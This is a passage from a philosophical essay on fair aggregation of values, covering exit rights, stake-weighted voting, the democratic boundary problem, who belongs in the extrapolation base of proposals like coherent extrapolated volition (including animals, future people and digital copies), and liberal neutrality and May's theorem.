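Nozick suggests analysing his model with the economic concept of the core. An arrangement is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and relying on what they can produce themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob could produce 40 units each alone or 100 together, and a third person cannot produce anything. In the core, Alice and Bob must have at least 40 each and 100 between them, which leaves nothing for the third person, just as the two rivals for the world left nothing for a being with no power. The right to leave protects people only to the extent that others would lose something if they left. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, notes that for the old, the sick and the poor, a minimal state with a free market can look more like a nightmare than a dream.

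Those who do have something to offer may still be unable to move. Alexander hopes that oppressors would relent if their workers could easily go elsewhere, but he doubts that many people would leave. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, which he attributes to property, friends, family and jobs. This is an observation, not a careful study, and people might also stay because the differences between states are too small to bother them. But it suggests that a community can treat its members badly for a long time before many leave.

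In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat argue against Kukathas that a right not to be stopped from leaving a community is not enough, because people also need the capabilities to leave. Somebody would have to provide those capabilities, perhaps against the community's wishes, and this would bring back the authority that Kukathas wanted to avoid.

Being able to leave can also help people be heard. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey suggest that easier divorce may have improved decisions within marriages, because wives who could leave had more bargaining power. They think that in small groups speaking up often works better than threatening to leave, since it conveys more about what a person wants. On their view, a community that refuses its members a say cannot justify this just by telling them they are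 free to leave, especially if leaving would mean losing their jobs or families.

Children present a harder problem, because they did not choose their community and may not know about any others. Nozick says somebody must ensure that they learn about the alternatives, but Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that he admits to leaving the details unresolved. Alexander imagines a daughter in a conservative Christian colony who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. A UniGov class would teach her that other colonies exist, and UniGov would fly her to one if she asked. This would help her a great deal. The class is supposed to teach a basic view of the world without indoctrination, but her parents might well disagree that it does. Although they can choose nearly every other rule they live by, they could not refuse the class.

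Liberals also disagree about how far the right to leave excuses harm inside a community. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Weinstock describes two camps. Those who put autonomy first think the state should generally intervene when a community limits women's education or discriminates against gay people. Those who put toleration first tend to think the state has no wrong to correct as long as the people affected can leave.

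Even the second camp has a reason to intervene when the victims cannot leave. If a farmer keeps hens in cages within his own domain, offering them free travel to another domain doesn't help them. Either outsiders protect the hens, which limits his control over his domain, or the hens depend on his goodwill. Whether they have a claim to protection depends on their moral weight, and he can't be the only one to decide that.

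### Unequal shares and things that cannot be divided

Someone also has to decide how large each domain should be. A patchwork can use either Alice's weights or Bob's, and gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. The boundaries of a political archipelago would raise the same question. Alexander mentions reparations for groups that start with less and taxes on rich communities to benefit poor ones. UniGov would then need a view about what people are owed, which is much more than it needs to prevent wars.

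Some things cannot be divided into separate domains. Two colonies can set their own school rules, but they share one global climate. Guerrero, in *Power Inversion Democracy*, accepts that people could respect one another's freedom by each going their own way. But people also want to work on joint projects and respond to common threats, and they will disagree about how to do it.

Tests of fair division can also fail in such cases. Under one common test, a division is fair if no one would rather have someone else's share. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that this test is meaningless for public decisions, because everyone gets the same outcome and they differ only in how much they like it. The paper suggests giving everyone equal power over the decision instead, but a decision often affects some people much more than others.

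### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Separate domains are a special case of this rule. If only one person has a stake in what she believes or where she lives, she should have all the power over it, and if only one town has a stake in a decision, the town should make it. If everyone has roughly the same stake, as in most national elections, everyone should have an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think proportional power expresses equal respect better than equal votes do when stakes are very unequal, because equal votes could let people with little at stake overrule those who stand to lose a great deal.

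They also prove a result about majority voting. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to the interests of the worse off. When the group votes between *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the higher total of f(I) always wins, because the votes for *x* add up to what its supporters would gain from it and the votes for *y* add up to what *x*'s opponents would lose from it. A ranking by totals cannot produce a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*, as ordinary majority voting can.

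The three housemates can use this method to decide whether to divide the flat. With ordinary votes, the two who want red win however little they mind blue. With weighted votes and no extra priority for the worse off, the blue-lover's vote has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of *m* each, so division wins while *m* is below 1/2, as before. Making f the square root favours the blue-lover, because an all-red flat would leave that housemate with nothing. Each opponent's vote then has a weight of 1 − √(1 − m), and division wins while *m* is below 3/4. If *m* is 0.6, for example, using the square root changes the result from an all-red flat to a divided one.

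### Who measures the stakes

Choosing f is therefore a moral judgement, and so is deciding what counts as an interest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue is typically not enough to earn someone extra power. If merely disliking blue does not count as an interest, the two opponents have no stake in the third room, and its occupant can paint it blue even if *m* is enormous. If it does count, they may be able to overrule the occupant.

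Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice. They prefer a liberal egalitarian one, and think that measuring stakes any other way would sometimes make power work against justice. They don't ask for exact figures. People often know roughly who has most at stake before they know what anyone wants, so they still need a vote to find out what people want.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that this builds one theory of justice into the voting rule before anyone has voted on it. They would weight votes only by how much a decision affects each person. Suppose A, B and C vote on three proposals, each of which would help a different one of them immensely and slightly inconvenience the other two. Equal votes would defeat all three proposals, but weighted votes would pass them all, giving each person what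 matters most to them.

Angell and Huseby also object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more power to a person who is badly off but barely affected than to someone whose life plans depend on the result. This does not fit the theorem, in which a person barely affected by a decision normally has little weight. Their objection to relying on one theory of justice is stronger, but it also applies to their own proposal, which excludes interests in harming others and gives more importance to autonomy for people who have little of it. Both choices may be right, but neither follows from measuring how much people are affected. Angell and Huseby also acknowledge that collecting the information might be very difficult for officials, and perhaps too intrusive.

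People could report their own stakes, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A housemate who used much of theirs on the colour of the walls would have less left for choosing the sofa. But someone whose life depends on many decisions would have less voting power for each one than someone who cares about only one.

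Goodin and Tanasoca also want to equalise how much power each person has over the world. Angell and Huseby think this leads to odd results. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and want a say in Australia's border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert would get less of a say than Brita, even though the rules matter just as much to him.

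An equal budget also has to go to someone who can spend it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let trustees use the share of those who cannot represent themselves, and say that these could include animals. Alice and Bob would disagree about the size of a chicken's budget, just as they did about its trustee's bargaining power.

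## Who is counted at the start

Every rule for combining values starts from a list of whose values to include, and the rule cannot supply that list itself. Alice and Bob can argue about the size of a chicken's budget only if the chicken is on the list, and a being that is left off usually has no way to object.

### A vote on who may vote

Political theorists call the question of who makes up "the people" the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that the great philosophers of democracy had almost completely neglected it. Frederick Whelan argued in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that no democratic procedure can solve it, because a vote on who may vote requires voters to have been chosen already. Alice and Bob faced the same regress when they tried to choose who would vote on their weights.

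The popular rule of giving a say to everyone a decision affects can be circular, because who is affected depends on the options, and the options depend on who takes part. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only voters, and they are deciding what colour to paint the house. Their chickens don't care about the colour, so it seems fair to leave them out. But if the chickens had trustees with votes, one trustee might have proposed spending the money on a bigger coop, which would have affected the chickens a great deal.

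Robert Goodin avoids the circularity in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) by counting everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. The chickens then count even when the humans discuss only paint, but so does almost everyone else in the world. That result is strange for a household, but less strange for an agent that controls everything, since such an agent could affect everyone. Even then, somebody has to decide what it means to be affected. A hammer can affect both a crystal and a chicken, but only the chicken has interests that the hammer could harm.

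Another answer is to give a say to everyone who is subject to the rules. This suits existing states, because it leaves out foreigners who are only affected by a decision. But a state's own laws determine who may cross its borders and become subject to its other laws, so the answer assumes part of what it was supposed to determine. It is also unclear whether animals count as subject to the rules, since a law can't give a hen duties but can allow a farmer to keep her in a cage.

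In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2005), Gustaf Arrhenius suggests treating democracy as an ideal about who ought to have influence, and not only as a method of making decisions. We could then use the ideal to identify the right voters without a prior vote. This avoids the circularity only for people who already share the ideal, and Alice and Bob disagree about it.

### Starting from everyone alive

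A proposal about artificial intelligence makes the choice of members unusually explicit. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human, assuming its builders could make it pursue any goal they chose. He proposes that the AI act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in this sense he wants box B.

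The AI would work out such wishes for everyone and act where they agreed. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the procedure differs from simple majority voting. Yudkowsky intends it only as a starting point, which the AI would replace if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another procedure.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose idealised wishes the AI works out. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive at the time and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend "citizenship" to chimpanzees in a later round. He sees no reason to give the programmers a larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines that members of al-Qaeda are building the AI and want to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to include the whole world, not only people who share their religion, and he thinks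 they would give him the same advice. Including everyone also gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people are likely to settle on without discussion because it stands out. Adding the dead would complicate the list, and they cannot object to being left out. Small children and uncontacted tribes have no more power over the project than the dead, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring them seems unfair.

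A commenter on the page doubts that the list stands out so clearly, since other people might propose counting everyone who has ever lived, counting every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter adds that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to sabotage the agreement. Equal votes would take a lot of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are in a good position to sabotage it.

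This objection shows that the list of living humans has two purposes, keeping the peace and being fair, which can conflict. An uncontacted tribe cannot threaten the project, so a list drawn up only to keep the peace could leave it out. If the tribe is included out of fairness, its lack of power does not matter, and then it is hard to see why a chicken's lack of power should count against the chicken. Some defenders of a human list accept that it has nothing to do with moral status and includes only those whose cooperation the project needs. That position is consistent, but it favours the powerful, while a cosmopolitan wants to include beings who lack the power to demand it.

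### Whether the members would let others in

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the base:

- People may be wrong to think that mammals matter morally. If they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway.
- Extrapolated animals might have wishes that humans would regret including.
- People who do not care about animals may think it unfair to settle the question in advance. Those who do care can use their own influence to protect them.

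The page acknowledges that the first two reasons would also allow the builders to extrapolate only themselves, since they could also be wrong to include other people and might dislike what those people turned out to want. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which concerns fairness between humans who disagree about animals and does little to address fairness to the animals.

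Humans who care about a being may also have to give up even more when it is left off the list than when it has a low weight. Suppose only Alice and Bob are on the list, and each controls half the world. Bob still wants each of the two chickens to finish with 11/40 of the world, or 55% together. Alice gives them a tenth of her share, as usual, which provides 5%, so Bob has to give the other 50%, which is his entire share. When the chickens were on the list with Alice's low weights, he had to give up 91% of his share.

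In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses starting with living adults, who could later choose to include others. He thinks the treatment of borderline cases such as fetuses may make little difference, because there are relatively few of them. He worries more about outsiders such as animals and digital minds, because a minority of ungenerous people might be able to block protection for them if the AI acts only where there is broad agreement.

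Arbital is more hopeful. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a very capable AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Both predictions could be right. Yudkowsky suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under that rule, a minority might be able to stop people from creating new farms but not be able to get chickens added to the list. (Later in the same essay he withdraws the rule as a fixed part of the starting procedure, because it might make large improvements too difficult.)

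The page also argues that if extrapolated humans would not choose to include mammals, then including them was not right. It equates what is right with what a person's extrapolated wishes would favour, but the proposal combines everyone's wishes, so its result may differ from what one person's would favour. In a case where 90% of people would still want to own artificial people as slaves after extrapolation, the page accepts that the other 10% would have no reason to regard the majority's decision as better than their own. Similarly, if most people's extrapolated wishes excluded chickens, that would not show Bob that he was wrong to want them included.

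If the members could be wrong, it matters how likely each mistake is and how easily it could be corrected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that chickens ought to be on the list and, if so, an 80% chance that extrapolated humans would add them. Starting without the chickens then carries a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of wrongly excluding them for good. Starting with them carries a 50% chance of wrongly including them, assuming nobody can remove them later. Including them is still better if wrongful exclusion is more than five times as bad as wrongful inclusion. If the chance that humans would add them is only 20%, that threshold falls to 1.25 times.

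The choice of whom to include would hardly matter if everyone's extrapolated wishes were nearly the same. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares guesses that extrapolating only his own wishes would produce much the same future as extrapolating everyone's, perhaps because his extrapolated wishes would be to consult everyone. If so, including many people has little downside and reassures people. A commenter replies that "There is no neutral procedure", since people's values could end up in many different places depending on where they start and how the AI extrapolates them. In that case, people who are left out have good reason to worry.

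Leaving animals to human concern is especially risky without extrapolation. *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, by pedrochaves, radical_negative_one and Sotala, describes a rival proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which combines people's present goals and beliefs because extrapolation might lead too far from anything they recognise. This respects people as they are, but it gives chickens only the protection people already want to give them, with no prospect that better information would change anyone's mind.

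### A shorter list, and a veto

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting with a small group, such as winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. Scanning billions of brains might be impossible, and many people might refuse. A small group of similar people would also disagree less, so the AI would be more likely to reach a clear result. The post calls disenfranchising everyone else a minor harm compared with the joy and suffering at stake. It also rejects the al-Qaeda test. Its author would want terrorists to include all of humanity but still judges Nobel laureates a better choice.

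One reply is that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation already adds, and that there is little reason to think great scientists are especially good people. Another commenter mentions a random sample, which would deal with the practical problem much better. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the share holding a given view would usually be within about three percentage points of the share in the whole population. A sample that size, like a list of laureates, would almost certainly miss a people of 5,000, however strongly they felt about their land.

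The opposite worry is that a universal list includes too many bad people. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He thinks the builders may switch the AI off, but that changing its rules to get a better answer would amount to taking over the world. He would allow at most about three attempts, because each one lets the builders influence the result.

Arbital later suggests a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone would want, then what the project's contributors would want, with more weight for those who contributed more. The contributors get a single vote to accept or reject the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. This resembles the attempts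 to stop self-only members from taking all the weight. But it adds a much shorter list of contributors, who have a veto, to the list of everyone whose wishes count, and neither list includes chickens.

One very hostile member in a hundred may be enough to make a long list dangerous. The page credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how this can happen when people bargain with random dictatorship as the default. Suppose 99 members would each use total power to give everyone a life worth 1, while the other member would give everyone else a life worth −100. If they fail to agree, each of the 99 expects

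0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other members would be better off getting nothing than being hurt, so the hostile member can demand almost everything in return for not hurting them. Removing that member would solve the problem, but so would a different default, which would not give anyone the power to decide who is too hostile to count.

### Counting every being that can feel

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes that the AI should extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning beings that can have good or bad experiences. He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. The men's extrapolated wishes might well include treating women as equals, but few people would accept leaving women out, because there is a real chance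 that they would not. Moret argues that the same risk is greater for animals, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already cause immense suffering on farms for a slight gain in pleasure.

He is especially concerned about suffering on an enormous scale. People might spread wild animals to other planets, or run detailed simulations whose inhabitants could suffer. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and it might be hard to tell whether they were in pain. He therefore thinks that even a small chance that humans would neglect such beings is a strong reason to count them directly.

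Moret also appeals to the principle that everyone affected should have a say. This is a good answer to the objection that including animals would be undemocratic because most voters oppose it, since the dispute is about who should count as a voter. But he still needs a theory of which beings have interests. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so somebody has to estimate the chances and decide which are negligible. Some philosophers think that an AI with complex goals could have moral standing even if it felt nothing, and a list of sentient beings would leave it out.

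It is also unclear what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster. Moret points out that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so a lack of abstract thought is no special reason to exclude animals. That seems fair, but extrapolation would have to change a chicken much more than a human adult. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem about babies. There may be nothing in a six-month-old's mind that determines it should grow into an ordinary adult, and an AI that extrapolated it in isolation might turn it into something very strange. An extrapolated chicken might also reflect what the AI's designers consider an improvement more than anything in the chicken.

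Moret answers the objection that predators might vote for violence by saying that their potential victims would also be members, and that nothing is likely to matter more to them than avoiding intense suffering. This is plausible when the victims are numerous and the rule takes account of how strongly they feel, but less reassuring when members have equal votes. More than twenty billion chickens are alive today, compared with about eight billion people, so if they were the only members, equal votes would give chickens over 70% of the total. Unequal votes would avoid this, but the designers would have to estimate how much each species can feel or adopt a view about status, as in the disputes over the correct weighting.

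Moret is not sure that anyone should try his proposal. A small error could lead the AI to create vast numbers of digital minds without noticing that they were suffering. People who wanted a human-only list might also react so strongly that animals ended up worse off than if nobody had tried to include them. Animals depend on people under either list, because a human-only list helps them only if people are generous after extrapolation, and Moret's helps them only if the designers recognise which beings can feel and interpret those beings' wishes correctly.

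### Members who do not exist yet

Neither list settles what to do about beings who might exist later. In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, the blogger Alex Mennen uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI combining everyone's wishes should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. He notes that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If an AI instead added up the wishes of a changing population, people would have a reason to create, destroy or modify other people to shift the total in their favour.

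The AI would have the same incentive if it tried to satisfy whoever existed after it acted. Suppose two humans each have half of what they want, and the AI creates 998 minds that want only to see a light switched on. Average satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.999, although neither human has gained anything. Moret rejects this version for that reason. In his version, only beings that already exist influence what the AI does next, and new beings gain influence once they exist. The existing members would know this and avoid creating minds whose wishes they did not want to take into account.

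Moret's version prevents the AI from choosing its own electorate, but members might still abuse the power to add new members. Suppose three members have equal influence, and two of them usually disagree with the third. Under majority rule, the two could create seven minds that share their views, reducing the third member's influence from 1/3 to 1/10. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent this, but would also let one member block the birth of people everyone else would welcome.

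A list fixed at the start avoids both problems but gives later generations no direct say. They would depend on the concern of the original members, who might well care about their grandchildren but would probably care less about strangers a thousand years later. Adding future people to the original list does not work either, because who will exist depends partly on what the members decide, which is the same circularity that arose with affected interests.

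### One member, many copies

Copying could change a vote much faster than having children. *Ideas wanted*, a post asking how democracy could survive if software could run human minds, points out that "one person, one vote" is no longer simple once a person can copy themselves repeatedly. Suppose three members have one vote each, and one of them makes copies that share that member's views. Two copies would give the copier's side a majority, with three of five votes, and nine would raise its share from the original 1/3 to 10/12, or 83%.

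If all three members made nine copies of themselves, each side would again have a third of the influence, and they would have spent resources on 27 extra minds for no political gain. Each would still have a reason to make copies, since whoever stopped first would lose influence. Members that cannot copy themselves, such as ordinary humans and chickens, would lose almost all of theirs.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. Such claims might come from the number of minds, or from single minds that gain much more than humans do from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper does not separate these two cases sufficiently, and the difference matters when choosing a rule. Putting everyone's utilities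 on a 0–1 scale would prevent one mind with a thousand times the usual capacity for joy from outweighing a thousand people. It would not reduce the combined weight of a thousand minds with ordinary capacities, because each would have its own scale.

Several rules could limit the effect of copying. The table shows what happens when one of three members makes nine copies, and the copies continue to agree with one another:

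| Rule | Copier's side at first | Copier's side after 20 years | Each copy's eventual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind has a vote | 83% | 83% | 1 |
| Copies share the original's vote | 33% | 33% | 1/10 |
| Copies share a vote for 20 years, then have one each | 33% | 83% | 1 |
| Only the original votes | 33% | 33% | 0 |

Sharing a vote seems reasonable when the copies are first made and are nearly identical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that dividing bargaining power between copies likewise removes the gain from splitting. But after twenty years the copies may have different friends, jobs and opinions, and it would be hard to justify giving one of them a tenth of a neighbour's vote because of how she came into existence. With a waiting period, she would eventually get a full vote, but a patient member could still win a majority by copying herself. If the rule applied only to exact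 copies, members could make slightly altered ones instead.

Giving a newcomer influence means taking some from existing members. If everyone gives up a share, members can gain power by creating allies. If only the creator does, the other members are protected, but newcomers may start with very little influence, through no fault of their own. Shulman and Bostrom recommend planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. This could prevent some of these conflicts, but the planners would be choosing the future members.

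Animals raise the problem even without new technology. Suppose Alice and Bob's world uses Bob's equal weights, and Bob is the trustee who acts for both chickens. He controls his own quarter and theirs, or 75%. If he breeds six more chickens, each of the ten members has a tenth of all control, and Bob directs 90% of it. Alice's share has fallen from a quarter to a tenth, even though nobody has changed the weights. If Alice and Bob each kept a quarter and all eight chickens shared the remaining half, each chicken would have only a sixteenth.

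## Equal treatment or equal results, and how much the rule matters

When Bob bred six more chickens, Alice's share fell from a quarter to a tenth, although the rule still gave every member the same amount. Alice could reasonably say that the result was biased against her, which is an appeal to neutrality of effect. Bob could reasonably reply that the rule treated everyone alike, which is neutrality of treatment. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which of these a government owes its citizens, and many of their arguments also apply to an agent choosing weights.

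### What liberals ask of the state

Liberal neutrality is the principle that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of what makes a life good. *Neutrality, Political* describes it as an extension of older liberal principles of toleration. On this view, a state that has no official church should also have no official way of life. Perfectionists disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that they draw conclusions about ethics or politics from an objective account of the good. A perfectionist might subsidise opera, for example, on the grounds that it is more valuable than other entertainment.

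Supporters of neutrality have mostly wanted to limit the state's reasons, not to equalise its results. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a general view about life and right and wrong) over another. He thought equal results were impracticable. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Kymlicka defended liberals against the charge that a neutral state is biased towards individualistic ways of life, but he accepted that liberal principles affect ways of life unequally. If the law lets people leave a dull community, it will probably shrink. A fair division of money also makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals offer no compensation in either case, so they cannot be asking for neutrality of effect.

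Patten thinks that a test of the state's reasons would pass some policies that are not neutral. Suppose legislators give one church special privileges because an alliance with the majority's religion will strengthen the state's authority, not because they think the church's teachings are true. They have not judged any religion to be better, but their policy favours one. Weights can be biased in the same way. An agent might adopt Alice's weights because humans could sabotage an arrangement they disliked and chickens could not. That reason involves no judgement about whose values are better, yet it leaves each chicken with 4.5% of control because chickens are weak.

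Patten instead compares what the state gives to each way of life. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money treats them equally, even if one needs more to succeed. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival at 25% treats the two ways of life unequally, even if the difference does not change how many people follow each. Patten also imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever hold a game. The town has treated the two sports equally, although only the softball players gain much.

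Bob resembles the philanthropist because he gives every member the same amount. But Patten's case for equal treatment usually assumes that people already have fair shares of resources. He objects to a town building an expensive lacrosse ground out of general taxes, because residents who don't care about lacrosse have to pay for other people's hobby. Moral weights help determine what a fair share is. If each chicken is owed a quarter of the world, Alice's weights give part of the chickens' share to humans. If each is owed 4.5%, Bob's weights give part of the humans' share to chickens. Alice and Bob can therefore each raise Patten's objection against the other.

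Patten also says a state need not accommodate ways of life that would deprive others of a fair chance to live by their own values. Someone who demands that chance for himself while denying it to others contradicts himself. This contradiction could explain why an agent need not accommodate a miser who plans to take everyone's share, but it gives no reason to exclude a chicken, which makes no demands and so cannot contradict itself.

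### Helping, hindering and doing nothing

The philosopher Joseph Raz attacked the idea of a neutral state in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Iwasa explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) that Raz defines neutrality strictly. To be neutral, someone must help or hinder each side equally, and must do so because the effect on each side is equal.

Raz borrows an example in which two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The father can be neutral, but this will not seem fair to the younger child. Raz concludes that neutrality and fairness are different, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral. Patten considers a similar objection to his own view: someone who stands by while a bully attacks a weaker person has a strange claim to be impartial.

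Raz also argues that it can be impossible to say who is being neutral. When Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay had no relations with either. Suppose Uruguay could have sold them something that was useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and had to start supplying it to be neutral. But most people would say that a neutral country must not start supplying one side in the middle of a war. Whether Uruguay helps or hinders depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare its behaviour with. Raz holds that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

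The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what the two sides could rationally expect when they went to war. If neither was counting on Uruguay, Uruguay hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that rational people can expect different things in the same circumstances. That is true, but it shows only that expectations sometimes don't settle the question. Where both sides expected the same thing, Sadurski's answer seems good enough.

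Alice and Bob have no such shared expectation. Under Alice's weights, each chicken loses about 20 percentage points of control if the baseline is equal shares, but gains 4.5 points if the baseline is the humans keeping everything. The baseline plays the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining, and the two humans could dispute it for the same reasons.

A state might avoid some of this by being neutral about less. Raz calls neutrality narrow if it covers only what the two sides want only because of their conflict, such as weapons. A country that goes on selling food to one side can still be narrowly neutral. Raz doubts that this is enough when people disagree about how to live, because almost everything is useful for living well. Sadurski answers that one can often isolate the relevant resources. Someone who wants to become a priest in a militantly atheist state will not be satisfied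 with better sports facilities, so the state can try to be neutral about what the priesthood needs and ignore the rest. This may work for priests, but control over a share of the world is useful for nearly every purpose, so a dispute about moral weights is closer to the kind of conflict Raz had in mind.

### What the chooser's advantage rules out

Whoever chooses the weights has nothing to correct, while anyone who disagrees must either pay to correct the division or live with one they think is unjust. So whenever people disagree about the weights, the weighting cannot be neutral in its effects, even if everyone receives the same share.

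Bob's aim can be neutral between himself and Alice even if he knows that the result will benefit him more, so his advantage does not show that he was aiming for it.

Bob's justification for his weights is more open to attack. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes the philosopher Charles Larmore's criticism of John Stuart Mill for the same weakness. Larmore thinks that Mill's principles about when the law may interfere are neutral between ways of life, but that their justification is not, because Mill appealed to the controversial value of individuality. Bob's weights let all members use their control as they wish, but he defends them by saying that the capacity to suffer is what counts, and Alice disagrees.

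The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, argues that any argument for a neutral state supports one idea of politics against others, such as theocracy. Patten accepts this but does not think it damages his view. He wants the state to be neutral because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values, and he admits that some people reject this value. He also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. An agent could defend a weighting in the same way, but it could no longer claim that the weighting takes no side in the dispute between Alice and Bob.

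Neutrality of treatment holds up best, at least between the two humans. Alice's weights give her and Bob 45.5% of control each, and Bob's weights give them 25% each, so neither set gives the chooser a larger share than the dissenter. The dissenter is like the cricket players, who may use the field as freely as anyone but get less out of it. But the cricket players lose out because few other people share their taste, which the town did not cause, while Alice loses out because Bob's rule gives the chickens more than she thinks they should have. Since she objects to the chickens' share, telling her that her own share equals Bob's does not answer her complaint.

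### Treating voters alike and options alike

Social choice theory has separate conditions for being fair to people and being fair to the proposals they disagree about. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May used both in a theorem about votes between two options. He showed that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets these conditions:

- The rule always gives a result, although the result may be a tie.
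- Anonymity: it does not matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality between options: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option can affect the result. If the numbers are equal and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality between options requires the result to switch along with the votes, so it can only be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for an option breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for it cannot undo the win. The option with more votes therefore wins.

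Suppose Alice votes for her own weights and Bob votes for his. Majority voting gives a tie, but the agent in charge needs an answer. No rule can break the tie without favouring a voter, favouring an option or using chance. Imagine that a rule picks Alice's weights, and then Alice and Bob exchange votes. Each option still has one vote, so anonymity (treating voters alike) requires the rule to pick Alice's weights again. But both voters have switched sides, so neutrality (treating options alike) requires it to pick Bob's weights instead.

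Every ordinary way of breaking a tie violates one of the two conditions. A chair with a casting vote has more power than the other voters, and a rule that keeps the existing arrangement favours one of the options. If the agent chose whichever weights were more equal, it would treat Alice and Bob alike as voters but always select Bob's proposal.

A compromise can sometimes avoid the problem. If the average of the two proposals is also on the ballot, both humans rank it second, and a rule can select it without favouring either human or either original proposal. But a third option doesn't always help. Suppose three voters rank X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so only their names distinguish them, and again no rule can select one without favouring a voter or an option.

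May's conditions protect only those who vote, so a vote with an unfair electorate can easily meet them. Majority voting is also not neutral in its effects. If 51 people share Alice's view and 49 share Bob's, Alice's weights take full effect.

### Whether a lottery is neutral

A coin toss satisfies both anonymity and neutrality between options if these conditions apply to chances rather than results. Alice's and Bob's weights each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and exchanging votes or relabelling the proposals doesn't change those chances. The toss also fits the spirit of Raz's definition, at least before the coin lands, if the agent uses it because it gives both sides equal chances.

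The designer of a lottery still has to decide what gets an equal chance. If the list contains Alice's weights, a nearly identical version of them and Bob's weights, drawing an option at random gives Alice's side a two-thirds chance. Drawing either Alice or Bob at random, and letting that person choose, gives each side a one-half chance. Both methods treat the items they draw from equally. Drawing a voter is harder to manipulate by adding options, but adding voters can still change the odds.

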